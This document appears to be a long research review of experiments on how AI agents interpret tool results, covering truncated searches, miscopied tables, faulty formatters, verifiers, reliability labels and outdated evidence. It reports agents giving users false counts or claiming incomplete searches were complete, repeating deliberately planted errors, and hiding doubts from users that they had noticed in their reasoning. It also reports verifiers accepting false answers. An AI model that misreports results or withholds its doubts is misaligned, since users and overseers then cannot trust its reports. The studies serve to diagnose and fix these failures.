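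An instruction that named the report as authoritative almost stopped agents from skipping it, and agents that saw the right value then used it about 99% of the time. An instruction to round correctly, without naming a file, did not help. Placing reports inline whenever they fitted worked about as well as naming the report. The size of the loss depends on the questions, whose answer options often differed only in the last digit, and the GPT models ran at default settings. But when a tool produces several files, it takes little effort to identify the authoritative one in the result.

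Saved output can contain passwords or other secrets, which the harness Joshi describes does not remove. When a harness has to clear old results, Joshi suggests keeping one line for each, such as "ran X, exit 0, 40 lines", so that the agent can still see that a result existed. Joshi has not tested whether this helps.

### Reading a long result that arrives whole

A model can also misread a complete result. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,298 questions about JSON results from real services, including hotel booking, car rental and company filings. The JSON results averaged 24,000 to 74,000 characters, depending on the service.

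When the researchers lengthened results from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7% and Mistral-large's by 91%. In the longest results, the models tended to do better when the answer was near the end, so a harness that keeps only the start of a result would delete the part these models read best. By contrast, Petrova and colleagues found that order hardly mattered, perhaps because a list of file names is much easier to read than 80,000 tokens of nested JSON.

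Some errors were values from the wrong record, such as the floor area of a different type of hotel room. Others came from fields with similar names, such as "name", "room_name" and "name_without_policy" in one service's results. When Kate and colleagues removed everything irrelevant to the question, the results became 12 times shorter and accuracy rose by 8 to 38 percentage points. They used the known answers to decide what to remove, so a real formatter, which wouldn't have those answers, would improve accuracy less.

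A model can instead write a short program that extracts the answer from the JSON. This was more accurate than reading for 13 of the 15 models overall, and for all of them on questions that required filtering or combining records. For simple lookups, 10 models did better by reading. On questions that combined records, switching GPT-4o from reading to code corrected 40% of its answers and made 2% wrong. On lookups, it corrected 1% and made 14% wrong. These models are now old, and current ones would probably score higher. Anyone with the recorded result can also rerun the code, an advantage that does not depend on the model's age.

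### Copying a table or sending it past the model

When a user asks for a list of flights, the model usually rewrites every value from the tool result, and it can change or omit some of them. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* (2026), Hoang measured these errors in a commercial travel agent, running 50 queries in each of four conditions, for 200 trials. In three conditions, the model had to present a list of real flights as a Markdown table, as a block of JSON, or as JSON that followed a fixed schema. It corrupted 11 to 13% of the cells in each format, with errors such as wrong times, shortened names and missing rows. The schema made no difference on average, since it checks only the form of a value.

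Hoang's measure scores a whole table as zero if the number of rows is wrong, so the percentage does not mean that one cell in eight contained a wrong value.

In the fourth condition, the application sent the tool's records directly to the user's screen, in a data stream separate from the model's text. The model never rewrote the records, so the copy was exact by design. This method was also 3.8 times faster than the Markdown version. The trials tested only presentation, since the model received the finished list and did not have to interpret a user's request.

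*Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026) tests how an agent handles follow-up requests about a table of results, such as "only afternoon departures". In one version, the model kept the table in its prompt and rewrote it after each request. In the other, a program stored the records, and the model saw only a count and the search settings. The model turned each request into a filter, which the program applied to display the matching rows. Over 24 conversations, each run three times, the filtering version got 92.3% of 339 turns entirely right and the rewriting version got 45.7%. A single missing row made a turn wrong. When Hoang scored only the cells of rows that could be matched, the figures were 98.2% and 82.7%.

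Longer tables were much harder to copy. Hoang gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the first few rows of a fixed list, then progressively more, and made the same request each time. It answered correctly in 83% of runs with 5 rows, 44% with 25 and 6% with 100, while direct delivery made no errors at any length. More capable models could copy longer tables. GPT-4o-mini already failed with fewer than 10 rows, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was still right half the time at 198. Current models can probably copy longer tables.

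Most of the errors were omissions. In one conversation, the model reproduced only 55 of the 74 flights in the tool result, all of them real. When the user then asked for afternoon departures, the model filtered its own shortened table and listed 45 flights, although the correct number was 11. A verifier that checked each of the 55 flights against the tool result would have missed the error, because it would not have looked for the 19 missing flights. The model invented whole tables only when the flight search had not returned the data the user asked about.

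Hoang works for AwardWise, the company that runs this agent. The two versions differ in how they store the records as well as in who writes them out. The tests of table length partly separate the effects of these two differences. They scored only the first request after the search, when there was no earlier answer to corrupt, so rewriting alone was enough to cause the decline.

Direct delivery can still show the wrong rows. In 22 of its 26 failures, the model chose the wrong filter, so the user saw real flights that did not match the request. Direct delivery also copies old or mistaken data unchanged, so the screen still needs to show dates.

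More importantly, direct delivery cannot interpret the records. Hoang left out turns that compared flights paid for with points against flights paid for with cash, and dropped the question "which day is cheapest?" because it could refer to the lowest fare or the average, in points or in cash. Yet these are the questions people want an agent to help with. To recommend a flight, a model has to read at least some of the records or call a tool that compares them, and its explanation is new text that may contain errors. An application could reduce copying errors by having the model name a record and inserting the price itself. The model would still be making its own claim about which flight suits the traveller best, and an exact table beside that claim might make it look better supported than it is.

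### Data that never reaches the harness

Information that a tool leaves out stays missing even if the harness delivers the tool's result in full. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited tools in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases. An agent reaches each database through an API (the database's interface for other programs) and a wrapper (the code that turns the API's response into a tool result). Singh and colleagues define a silent failure as a call that appears to succeed but returns incomplete or ambiguous information without adequately disclosing the problem.

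A language model first compared each database's documentation, website, API and wrapper to suggest possible failures. An agent then ran queries designed to trigger them. Two authors manually checked 198 test cases from 15 databases and confirmed 91 failures, including 52 in the API and 25 in the wrapper. The most common problem was missing data or fields (38 occurrences), followed by problems with searching, filtering or ranking (20).

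The search tool for EMDB, a database of molecular structures, returns at most 1,000 rows, although the database has more than 61,000 entries. Results from CTIS, the European Union's register of clinical trials, were split into pages, so the agent misjudged how complete they were. The wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of microbes, dropped quality measures that the API had returned for each genome. The database ChIP-Atlas reports statistical significance on a logarithmic scale, and the agent described a score of 500 as a raw count. That error was the agent's own, but a label giving the scale might have prevented it.

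The 91 confirmed failures are 46% of the test cases, but this is not an estimate of how often scientific tools fail, because the researchers chose databases and wrote queries where they already suspected a problem. For the same reason, the small number of failures they traced to the agent's interpretation does not show that agents interpret results well. They also noticed that the agent generally reported obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often did not mention possible truncation, though they did not measure how often.

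Knowing where a failure arises helps a developer choose a repair. If the wrapper drops a field, the developer can add it back. If the API never supplies the field, the developer often can't recover it, but the wrapper can still report that it is missing.

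## Experiments that reword an unchanged tool result

When an agent misreports a search, the cause may be the tool, the text that describes the tool's result, or the model. To isolate the effect of the text, Jeffries took fixed results from the archive assistant described earlier, worded each one in two ways, and compared what agents claimed after reading each version. The Pilsudski Institute in New York uses the assistant to search its historical documents. The assistant's tools worked correctly, but the text from their formatters had led an agent to give users wrong or incomplete information.

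### Four kinds of missing information

Jeffries sorts the archive's faulty formatters into four families. Completeness faults hide how many records matched. For example, a search for the year 1920 printed "Found 20 document(s)" although 4,772 matched. One search could return at most 20 documents, and 90 years in the archive have more matches than that. The keyword search had a limit of 10 and the same style of opening line.

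Scope faults hide how much the tool searched. For example, searches inside a document had a million-character limit, but the formatter mentioned it only when the tool found the word. The reader needs to know about the limit when the tool finds nothing, because the word may be in the unread part. Of the 14 documents with a transcript over the limit, 7 contained at least one word that appeared only in that part.

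Uncertainty faults present an estimate as exact, as with the page numbers the tool guessed from a word's position. Identifier faults omit the numbering system a number belongs to. Jeffries calls this family "provenance", though the word usually covers much more. In a real incident, such a fault led an agent to cite a document number as a scan number, which produced a valid-looking reference to the wrong item.

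### The design and the main result

Jeffries built 40 cases, ten for each family. Each case is one tool call with a known correct answer and two descriptions of its result. For the 1920 search, the descriptions begin like this:

```
Incomplete: Found 20 document(s) from 1920-1920
Complete:   Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents with dates in 1920-1920
```

The complete version adds that 4,752 matching documents are not listed. Both versions then list the same 20 documents.

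Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered all 40 cases five times with each of the two wordings, for a total of 1,200 runs. The models received a short prompt with instructions to be accurate and concise and a note that the user could not see the tool result.

Before the main run, Jeffries listed which claims an answer to each case could and could not make. A claim was forbidden if the database contradicted it or the evidence could not support it, unless the answer qualified it somewhere. Two models graded the answers and agreed on 96% of them, and a human settled the rest. A human also graded 36 answers without seeing the models' grades, and matched the final grade on 35. Jeffries used eight cases to correct the grading instructions and took the main results from the other 32.

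| What the incomplete wording hid | Forbidden claims, incomplete wording | Forbidden claims, complete wording | Reduction in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 120 of 120 (100%) | 9 of 120 (8%) | 92 (80 to 100) |
| Completeness | 74 of 120 (62%) | 0 of 120 (0%) | 62 (46 to 78) |
| Uncertainty | 120 of 120 (100%) | 24 of 120 (20%) | 80 (73 to 87) |
| Identifiers | 120 of 120 (100%) | 113 of 120 (94%) | 6 (2 to 11) |

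Each group of 120 answers comes from only eight cases, and the intervals account for this. For three of the families, the effect is far too large to be due to chance.

The rates for the incomplete wording reflect the formatters more than the models. In the scope cases, an agent that reported a word as absent was only repeating the tool result. Forbidden claims are a broader category than unsupported claims because they include false statements, such as this one, that the agent had good reason to believe.

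A different problem with the 62% for completeness is that it could be well below the share of users who would be misled. Jeffries forbade "the archive has 20 documents" but allowed "the search found 20 documents", which is true of the search. The agents avoided the forbidden form in 46 of 120 answers. But the user had asked how many documents the archive has for 1920, and someone who reads "the search found 20" will probably take 20 as the answer.

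With the complete wording, some agents still stated an estimate as fact, partly because of the second, unmarked page number described earlier.

### Why labels on identifiers failed

In the identifier cases, the user wanted a scan number to enter in the archive's scan viewer. The tool result contained a document number and a link to the archive, but no scan number. With the complete wording, agents correctly said that the result didn't include a scan number in only 7 of 120 answers. In the rest, they usually presented the document number as the scan number, and sometimes used part of the link.

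The complete wording changed very little in these cases. In the example that Jeffries prints, the only change was from "[1064]" to "[doc:1064]". The label correctly identifies the number shown, but the agent has to infer that the number the user wants is missing. In the other three families, the complete wording supplied the exact fact needed for the answer, such as the total of 4,772. Adding a line such as "This result contains no scan numbers" would have made the comparison fairer, but Jeffries did not test this.

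*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides some support, from commercial data services, for Jeffries's view that code should enforce the difference between numbering systems. One people-search service accepted at least 18 department names, but its description gave only one example, "executive". Twelve models had to search it for people in other departments. In all 88 attempts, they guessed plausible names, such as "engineering", and the service returned zero people without an error. When the researchers put the accepted names in the tool's schema, this happened in none of 89 attempts.

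The schema did two things at once, however. It let a program reject a wrong value, and it also showed the models the right ones. For two other inputs, the descriptions listed the accepted values in ordinary prose, which no program could enforce, and the models failed in only 9 of 178 attempts. Models apparently do well with a complete list in either form and badly with a partial hint. That fits the idea that "doc:" failed because it gave too little information, not because labels cannot work. (Li and colleagues are affiliated with Monid, the company whose software carried the calls.)

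Enforcement is still worthwhile because it works even when the model misreads a tool result. But it protects only tool calls. In Jeffries's experiment, the agent gave the wrong number directly to the user, so no tool could reject it. An application could prevent that error by creating the scan reference from a stored record instead of having the model write it.

### What verifiers accept

Jeffries tested whether the same wording also misleads the verifiers that many developers add to catch an agent's mistakes. For each case, Jeffries wrote one false answer and asked three models whether the tool result supported it. In the 30 cases about scope, completeness and uncertainty, the verifiers accepted the false answer in all 90 verdicts with the incomplete wording and in none of the 90 with the complete wording. Because the answer stayed the same, only the wording can explain the change. Labels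 again did little for identifiers, where acceptances fell from 18 of 30 to 14 of 30.

In the scope cases, these acceptances were not really mistakes, because the text supported the answer. They were less excusable in the completeness cases. The false answer about 1920 stated that the archive had exactly 20 documents and that the search had returned all of them. "Found 20 document(s)" does not establish this, so a strict verifier could have rejected the answer without knowing the true total, but no verifier did.

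Verifiers were nearly as likely to accept false answers that agents had actually written. With the incomplete wording, they accepted 95% of the false answers about scope, 92% of those about completeness and uncertainty, and 50% of those about identifiers.

These results don't show whether the verifiers lacked the ability to find the errors or only the information. Jeffries therefore ran a control with 46 false answers agents had written in the scope and completeness cases. Two verifiers judged each answer in four ways. They judged either whether it was supported or whether it was correct, and they saw either the tool result alone or the tool result with the missing facts added. The table shows the share of false answers the verifiers accepted.

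| Question | Tool result alone | Tool result and missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 88 of 92 (96%) | 56 of 92 (61%) |
| Is the answer correct? | 90 of 92 (98%) | 0 of 92 (0%) |

Asking about correctness instead of support made no useful difference when the verifiers had only the tool result. Adding the facts helped somewhat even when the question was about support. The verifiers still missed 61% of the errors in that case, but this may reflect a reasonable reading of the question, since the agent had never seen the added facts. When the verifiers had the facts and were asked about correctness, they caught every error.

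To catch an omission by the formatter, a verifier therefore needs evidence from outside the tool result, such as its own count of the matching records. In the control, Jeffries gave the verifiers the facts. A deployed verifier would have to find them itself, and if it used the archive's search tool, it would get the same "Found 20 document(s)" message.

### How much of the effect comes from disclosure

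These results are hard to interpret mainly because the complete wordings mixed facts with instructions. The problem is worst in the scope cases, where the incomplete text permitted the agent to report the word as absent and the complete text forbade it. An agent that ignored the character counts and followed only the instructions would have improved just as much. Verifiers could also have improved just as much without using the counts, because they could see that the false answer broke an explicit instruction in the tool result.

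Instructions alone can have large effects. Sethi and colleagues gave a model unusable tool results and, without changing those results, added a system prompt instruction to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering. The share of misleading responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. When they told the model to check the result but gave it no way to declare failure, the share fell only to 6.5%.

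There is also evidence that reporting a failure in the tool result is often enough to keep models from claiming success. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models tool results that reported a failure, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test. They kept the results fixed and varied the instructions. With no special instruction, the models claimed success in 22.8% of responses. An instruction to be transparent reduced this to 9.3%, and a required form with fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action reduced it to 0.8%.

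In the first three models tested, however, the errors without special instructions came mostly from requests that forced a choice between options, where the error rate was 85%, and requests to conceal the failure. For neutral requests, the rate was already near zero. Jeffries's questions were also neutral, so a plain statement of the limits might have been enough. The comparison is loose, since Zhu and colleagues used different tasks for each kind of request. An open failure is also harder to overlook than a search that covered 79% of a transcript, as in one of Jeffries's scope cases.

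Bronder's experiment on tables with a missing value isolates the effect of a fact more cleanly. After Qwen3-32B had made an unsupported claim, Bronder replayed the conversation with tool replies that had the same length and differed in one character. The model withdrew the claim in all 33 cases when the reply supplied a value that ruled it out, and in none when the reply supplied no value. Evidently, a fact can change a claim without any new instruction. But this fact was the missing value itself, whereas a search limit only shows that something is missing, and Qwen had made its claim even after reading that the value was missing and unknown.

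Smaller changes in presentation may have smaller effects. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested whether agents would act when a required record was unavailable. The researchers kept the tool responses fixed and presented the relevant ones to the agent as a package. With the package, DeepSeek acted in 18 of 43 cases instead of 23, GLM in 14 instead of 20, and Qwen in 13 instead of 23. The confidence interval for the change excluded zero for Qwen. All three models still acted without the record in at least 30% of cases.

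To settle the question for Jeffries's cases, someone would need to vary the facts and the instructions separately. For a search that read 1,000,000 of a transcript's 1,261,167 characters, the four versions could be:

| | No instruction | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Limit not stated | "No match found." | "No match found. Do not report the word as absent." |
| Limit stated | "No match found in the first 1,000,000 of 1,261,167 characters." | "No match found in the first 1,000,000 of 1,261,167 characters. Do not report the word as absent." |

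The disclosure-only arm, at the bottom left, is missing. If it did as well as the version at the bottom right, developers could keep instructions out of tool results, which would also avoid the security problem discussed earlier. Testing it would cost little, since all of Jeffries's model calls, including the pilots, came to $74.44.

Disclosure alone would probably work in the completeness cases, where the user asks for a number and the complete text contains it. The scope cases are harder to predict, because the agent has to draw the conclusion itself.

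### One turn, one system, known defects

Jeffries's agents received one tool result and had to answer at once. A deployed agent could search again, and the archive's real system prompt warns about some of these faults. The incomplete wording may therefore lead to false answers less often in practice than it did in the experiment.

However, agents do not reliably check when they can. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes a failure in an office-work benchmark where search tools return at most five results. The tool's description states this limit, but when a search returns five calendar events, the model assumes there are no others and stops. Li and colleagues let agents continue for up to four turns. Of 94 runs that ended with a misleading count of zero, the agent had tried another value in only 11, and none of those attempts found the missing records. In 41% of the 94, the agent told the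 user that no such people existed, and in 12% it invented a figure.

Results are better when the check is obvious. In a preliminary run for *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026), the prompt offered Claude Opus 5 a separate tool for verifying a record. The model used it in all 144 conversations and answered correctly every time. A tool result that discloses its limit may help partly by making the need for a check just as obvious, but Jeffries's one-turn design can't show this.

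The cases also come from faults that Jeffries already knew about, in a single system, so the rates are not estimates of how often such errors occur. The clearest example is the scope result, whose ten cases all come from the 7 documents, out of 17,807, that can trigger the fault. One document appeared in both the pilot and the main results, but leaving it out barely changed the rates. The effect of the wording is large, but few users of this archive would encounter the fault. The completeness fault affected every search for one of 90 years, so it was much more urgent to fix, even though its measured effect was smaller.

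Finally, every case had something wrong with it, so the study did not test whether the agent would say plainly that a search was complete when it was. Jeffries also counted false confidence but not needless caution. A formatter that adds warnings to every result might therefore reduce the number of forbidden claims while making the assistant less useful.

### An audit prompt for finding faulty formatters

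Developers can look for these faults in their own systems without knowing how common they are. Jeffries wrote a short prompt for an ordinary programming agent, which lists every formatter in a codebase and compares the text each one produces with what the code did. The agent looks for unstated search limits, shortened lists, unmarked estimates, ambiguous identifiers and any other text that a reader would take more broadly than the code justifies. For each fault, it must cite the line of code, quote the text and explain what an agent reading it would wrongly conclude. It uses real tool outputs if the developer has logged them and otherwise constructs examples. It must not fix anything.

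Jeffries ran the prompt on an old version of the archive's code with two programming agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Each found both faults still present in that version. Together they reported 12 more that Jeffries had not catalogued, including a search tool that retrieved five results and showed only three without mentioning the other two. Models instructed to refute the 12 findings confirmed them in substance, and a human reviewed some of them.

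This demonstration does not measure how well the prompt works, because its author already knew the faults in the archive and nobody has a full list of the faulty formatters against which to count the ones the prompt missed. Developers should also expect some false alarms. In Singh and colleagues' audit of scientific databases, a model also proposed the faults, and human reviewers confirmed fewer than half of the cases they checked. A formatter cannot omit a fact it never received, so an audit of formatters alone would also miss most of the failures that began in the databases' own interfaces.

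Jeffries then tried the prompt on two popular open-source agent systems and found a faulty formatter in each. In OpenClaw, it was the tool mentioned earlier that reported older messages as not found. A maintainer accepted Jeffries's correction before the paper was submitted. In Hermes, a file-search tool cut matching lines at 500 characters without marking the cut. Jeffries submitted a correction for this too, which was still awaiting a decision when the paper came out.

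## Experiments that add source and reliability labels

In Jeffries's experiment, the missing fact was often part of the answer. A label such as "Source: Reuters" or "Reliability: low" gives a model a reason to rely more or less on the tool's answer, but it doesn't supply an answer. When an agent's search results all repeat the same error, these labels barely change what the agent reports. They matter more when a model has to choose between two items with different labels.

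### How often agents repeat a planted error

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how far agents rely on tools by planting errors in the results of three tools and testing 14 models. The agents answered 418 factual questions using web search, summarised papers and novels with a sub-agent (a second language model that does part of the job), and solved 300 arithmetic problems with a tool that runs code.

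For the search questions, another model rewrote the results to include a predetermined wrong answer that fitted naturally into the text. For the question "Who is chancellor of Germany?", the plausible wrong answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. An unrelated wrong answer was the number 11, and an invented one was "Teslan Fengrave".

The adoption rate is how often the agent repeats the planted error in its final answer, counting only runs in which the error reached it. The override rate is the adoption rate for questions that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. It counts cases where the agent would probably have done better without the tool. The table gives the averages for plausible errors.

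| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The models adopted even the unrelated search errors 12.6% of the time. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after a search. More capable models did somewhat better. On 90 of the questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted 49 to 59% of the plausible errors.

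A high adoption rate partly reflects the experiment's design. Yang and colleagues removed the correct answer from the search results and altered the results of follow-up searches in the same way. An agent asked about something recent therefore had little evidence against the error, and adoption was higher for fast-changing facts (77%) than for facts that never change (60%). An answer that repeats the error is false, but the tool result supports it. Labeling the result as unreliable could change that, because the result would no longer establish the claim.

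### What the labels changed

Yang and colleagues then added labels to the false search results and retested six of the models. Each label was a source name or a reliability rating, and all results in a run had the same label. They used the system prompt to instruct the model to consider the source or "the stated reliability of each search result". In further runs, they included the labels without this instruction. With neither a label nor an instruction, the mean adoption rate was 75.4%.

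| Label on the false results | Adoption with the instruction | Adoption without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 72.4% | 74.5% |
| Reuters | 72.2% | 75.2% |
| Reddit | 72.0% | 74.8% |
| X | 71.1% | 74.9% |
| Reliability 0.10 | 71.5% | 75.3% |
| Reliability 0.50 | 71.8% | 74.7% |
| Reliability 0.95 | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| Reliability low | 70.3% | 73.8% |
| Reliability high | 74.9% | 74.6% |

Adoption was 70.3% with "Low" and 75.4% with no label, but only the labelled runs included the instruction, so the label may not explain the whole difference. Comparing "Low" with "High" keeps the instruction the same. On questions where the error reached the model under both labels, adoption was 4.4 percentage points lower with "Low" (95% interval 2.9 to 5.9), and it was lower for all six models. The numerical scores had a smaller effect. Adoption was 2.3 points lower with 0.10 than with 0.95, which was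 not significant after a correction for the many comparisons.

Labels without the instruction had no clear effect, so adding only a reliability field to a search tool probably won't help much.

The source named in the label also made little difference. Labels naming Reuters, a news agency, and Reddit, a discussion site, led to almost the same adoption rate. With each of the four source names, the rate was a few points lower than in the unlabelled runs, but this may be mostly an effect of the instruction on one model. GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate fell from 81.4% to about 69% with any source name, and to 74.6% even when the label was "High". This model accounts for about two thirds of the fall in the average for the Wikipedia label.

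All the results in a run had the same label and the same error, so the model could not use the label to pick a better result. It could only answer from memory or decline to answer. The results also kept their original web domains, so a result labelled "Reuters" could have an address on another site.

A more serious limitation of the label experiment is that it used only false results, so it doesn't show how often a "Low" label would make an agent reject a correct result. The same paper's prompt tests show that this kind of harm can occur. A prompt to compare each search result with prior knowledge lowered adoption to 67.6%, but it also lowered accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%. For Qwen3-30B, that accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%.

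A verification prompt that told the model to run one substantially different search if a result conflicted with what it knew avoided this drawback. Adoption fell to 70.0%, about as far as with the "Low" label, and accuracy with correct results stayed at 94.2%. In the experiment, a second search would normally return the same error, so the prompt might work better outside it, where another search can find the right answer.

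Reliability ratings that a model writes itself don't look more promising, though the evidence is thin. *ConflictScore* (2026), which introduces a measure of how models handle conflicting documents, includes a small trial in which a model judged how trustworthy the documents were before rewriting its answers. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

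### Doubts that never reach the user

Some models seem to repeat planted errors even after noticing a conflict, so a label that only draws attention to the problem may not help them. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning of two Qwen models, which expose it in full. In runs where the models adopted a plausible search error, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict 50% and 59% of the time. With the code executor, the figures were 88% and 96%, and in most of those runs the reasoning also contained the correct number.

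These two models warned users about the tool in only 1 of 1,401 such answers after a search and 12 of 528 after running code. Across all 14 models and every kind of error in these two tools, 4.2% of the 25,659 answers that adopted an error included a warning. Muse-Glimmer-30B wrote most of those warnings, and the rate without it was 1.5%.

The researchers' count of conflicts includes complaints about rounding or formatting, which are common when a model checks arithmetic. The GPT and Gemini models provide only summaries of their reasoning, so their lower rates do not show that they noticed fewer conflicts. The prompt also required every reply to end with a short final answer, and it did little to encourage warnings, although it did not forbid them.

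Still, the pattern is a problem for any label that depends on the model to act on it. Such a label must make the model doubt the result, and that doubt must then change the answer or reach the user. There is no obvious reason why models that already ignore their own doubts would treat a doubt raised by a label differently.

Giving the second step to code is safer. An application can print the reliability rating beside the answer, whatever the model writes. It can also require the model to fill in a status field before answering, which worked well in the experiment by Sethi and colleagues. Nobody seems to have tested such a field with reliability labels.

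### Changing only a statement's authority

Agents also choose actions, and some statements should not determine those choices even if they are true. For example, a note from a stranger may correctly give a customer's new address, but an agent should not rely on it to decide where to send a parcel. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested whether models' choices reflect this distinction. They wrote or adapted 450 tasks in which an agent must choose its next action, and they checked three decisions in each: which tool to call and two of the values to give it.

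Each prompt contained enough permitted evidence to determine the right action. The researchers added one more statement and labeled its source as either trusted and current or untrusted and external, keeping the statement's wording and position the same. Under a policy in the prompt, current user requests, trusted current records and explicit policies could decide an action, but external notes could not.

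A supporting statement agrees with the right action, such as "C3100 requests an item exchange" when the agent should exchange some items. A competing statement points to a different action, such as cancelling the order. Across five open-weight models, changing the marker from trusted to untrusted changed the decision in 5.4% of competing cases and 1.7% of supporting cases. A smaller effect is expected for supporting statements because the rest of the evidence already points to the same action.

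When the marker on a competing statement changed from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of decisions went from wrong to correct and 1.2% went from correct to wrong. Models made errors in 6.7% of decisions with no added statement, 12.2% with a trusted competing statement and 9.5% with an untrusted one. The untrusted marker therefore removed about half of the errors that the competing statement added. Some of the errors in the trusted case are forgivable, because the model had been given two permitted sources that disagreed.

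The marker's effect varied widely between models. It changed 15.0% of competing decisions for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the least accurate model, but only 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

The policy also reduced the error rate with untrusted competing statements, from 14.9% to 9.5%. Most of this improvement came from Mistral, whose error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek did not improve. But the policy also reduced errors when the competing statement was trusted, and the share of decisions that depended on the marker was about the same with the policy (5.4%) as without it (5.1%). The policy seems to have made the models more careful in general, rather than better at telling permitted from unpermitted sources.

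Liao and colleagues describe these as stress-test rates, since every task deliberately mixes good and bad evidence. The marker was also just a line of text in the prompt, so the experiment does not show whether a model keeps track of which tool a statement actually came from.

An untrusted statement can mislead a model more when better evidence is missing. In one task, the user had authorised two bags, but an old preference was for four. Qwen3-4B chose two. When the researchers deleted the user's authorisation, it chose four, and when they also deleted the old preference, it chose two again. This exact pattern, in which the model errs only when the permitted evidence is deleted and the unpermitted evidence remains, occurred in 2.4% of comparisons.

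### Larger effects when sources compete

Source names influence a model much more when it has to pick one item from several. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of news stories, research papers or products with the same content but different sources. The models sensibly favoured a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* when the topic was health, selecting it 96% of the time, compared with 19% when the topic was computer vision.

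The effect persisted with real articles. For each of 3,855 news events, the models chose among a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but not the articles, the choices shifted noticeably towards articles labelled with a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. Smaller models mostly had weaker preferences.

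The way a tool writes a source's name can also affect a model's preference for it. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the full name, but in only 53% when given the handle @apfactcheck. A tool that prints the handle instead of the full name may therefore lose part of the label's effect, and an impostor with a similar name might gain some of it.

These results are consistent with the small effects in web search. When two items are otherwise identical, even a slight preference can decide the choice. Khan and colleagues also asked the models to judge qualities such as journalistic standards, for which the outlet's name is relevant evidence. Finally, choosing an article is different from believing what it reports.

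In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) came closer to testing which sources models believe. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or product, and attributed each table to an invented source. Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. The ranking was the same for 11 of the 13 models when they could also reply that the question had no answer, although most models rarely used that option.

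Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference for the more credible one. This is a problem for search tools, which often return several pages that copy the same unreliable report. The effect on an agent's answers is hard to judge because Schuster and colleagues measured changes in the probability of each answer, and a small change in probability need not change the answer.

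These studies suggest that a tool should label each result separately, so that the agent can prefer one over another. If every result has the same label, as in the web-search experiment, the labels can't help the agent choose between them. Someone still needs to test this in an agent that runs its own searches and gets conflicting results with different labels.

### How much a label should count

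When a label states how accurate a source is, an experiment can show whether a model gives the label the right weight, because the correct response can be calculated from probability theory. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave small models four-choice questions with a hint naming one option. In one test, the prompt also stated how often the hint's source was right.

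Suppose the source names the correct option with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. It then names any particular wrong option with probability (1 − r)/3. By Bayes' rule, the hint should multiply the odds that the hinted option is correct by the ratio of these two probabilities, 3r/(1 − r). At r = 25%, which is chance, the ratio is 1 and the hint should change nothing. Below 25%, the hint should make the model less likely to choose the hinted option.

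The researchers measured the change in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should increase this change by 5.89, but it increased by only 1.46 for Qwen 3.5 2B and 0.40 for Gemma 4 E2B. Both models moved towards the hinted option even when the prompt stated that the source was never right. This weak response to stated accuracy resembles the response to the scores of 0.10 and 0.95 in web search, although those scores had no defined meaning.

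Blunt verbal labels worked better than numerical ones. When the hint was attributed to "my dog", the log-odds of the option it suggested rose by at least 2 on average, enough to take an option from 50% to about 88%. When it was attributed to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model, the log-odds still moved in the wrong direction, but rose by only 0.44, enough to take the same option to about 61%.

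Guo and colleagues also put hints inside a mock retrieved passage, which is closer to a tool result. A warning not to trust the passage reduced its effect on the models' answers by about 1 to 2 units of log-odds, but the effect remained well above zero. The two models tested have only a few billion parameters, and larger ones may respond better to such warnings. Until someone shows that they do, a developer who knows that a result is worthless should leave it out of the tool output and report the omission.

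## Experiments that change only the dates on evidence

A source name such as "Reuters" gives a model a mild reason to believe a result, but a date such as "last edited in March 2015" may decide the answer once the model compares it with the time the question is about. To test whether models make that comparison, researchers keep the evidence text fixed and change only the dates around it. Two studies from autumn 2026 seem to disagree. Models in one hardly reacted to a date that should have changed their answers, while models in the other reacted strongly to a date that should have made no difference.

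### Genuine documents that have expired

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 reversals of official guidance: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. For example, doctors once routinely prescribed beta-blockers after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally, but the guidance has since changed. For each reversal, the researchers recorded the current and formerly correct answers, with an official source for each answer.

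They asked every question without a document, then asked it again with one line of outdated guidance, introduced as documentation retrieved from a given year. The poisoning rate is the share of correct answers that the outdated line overturned:

P = W / N

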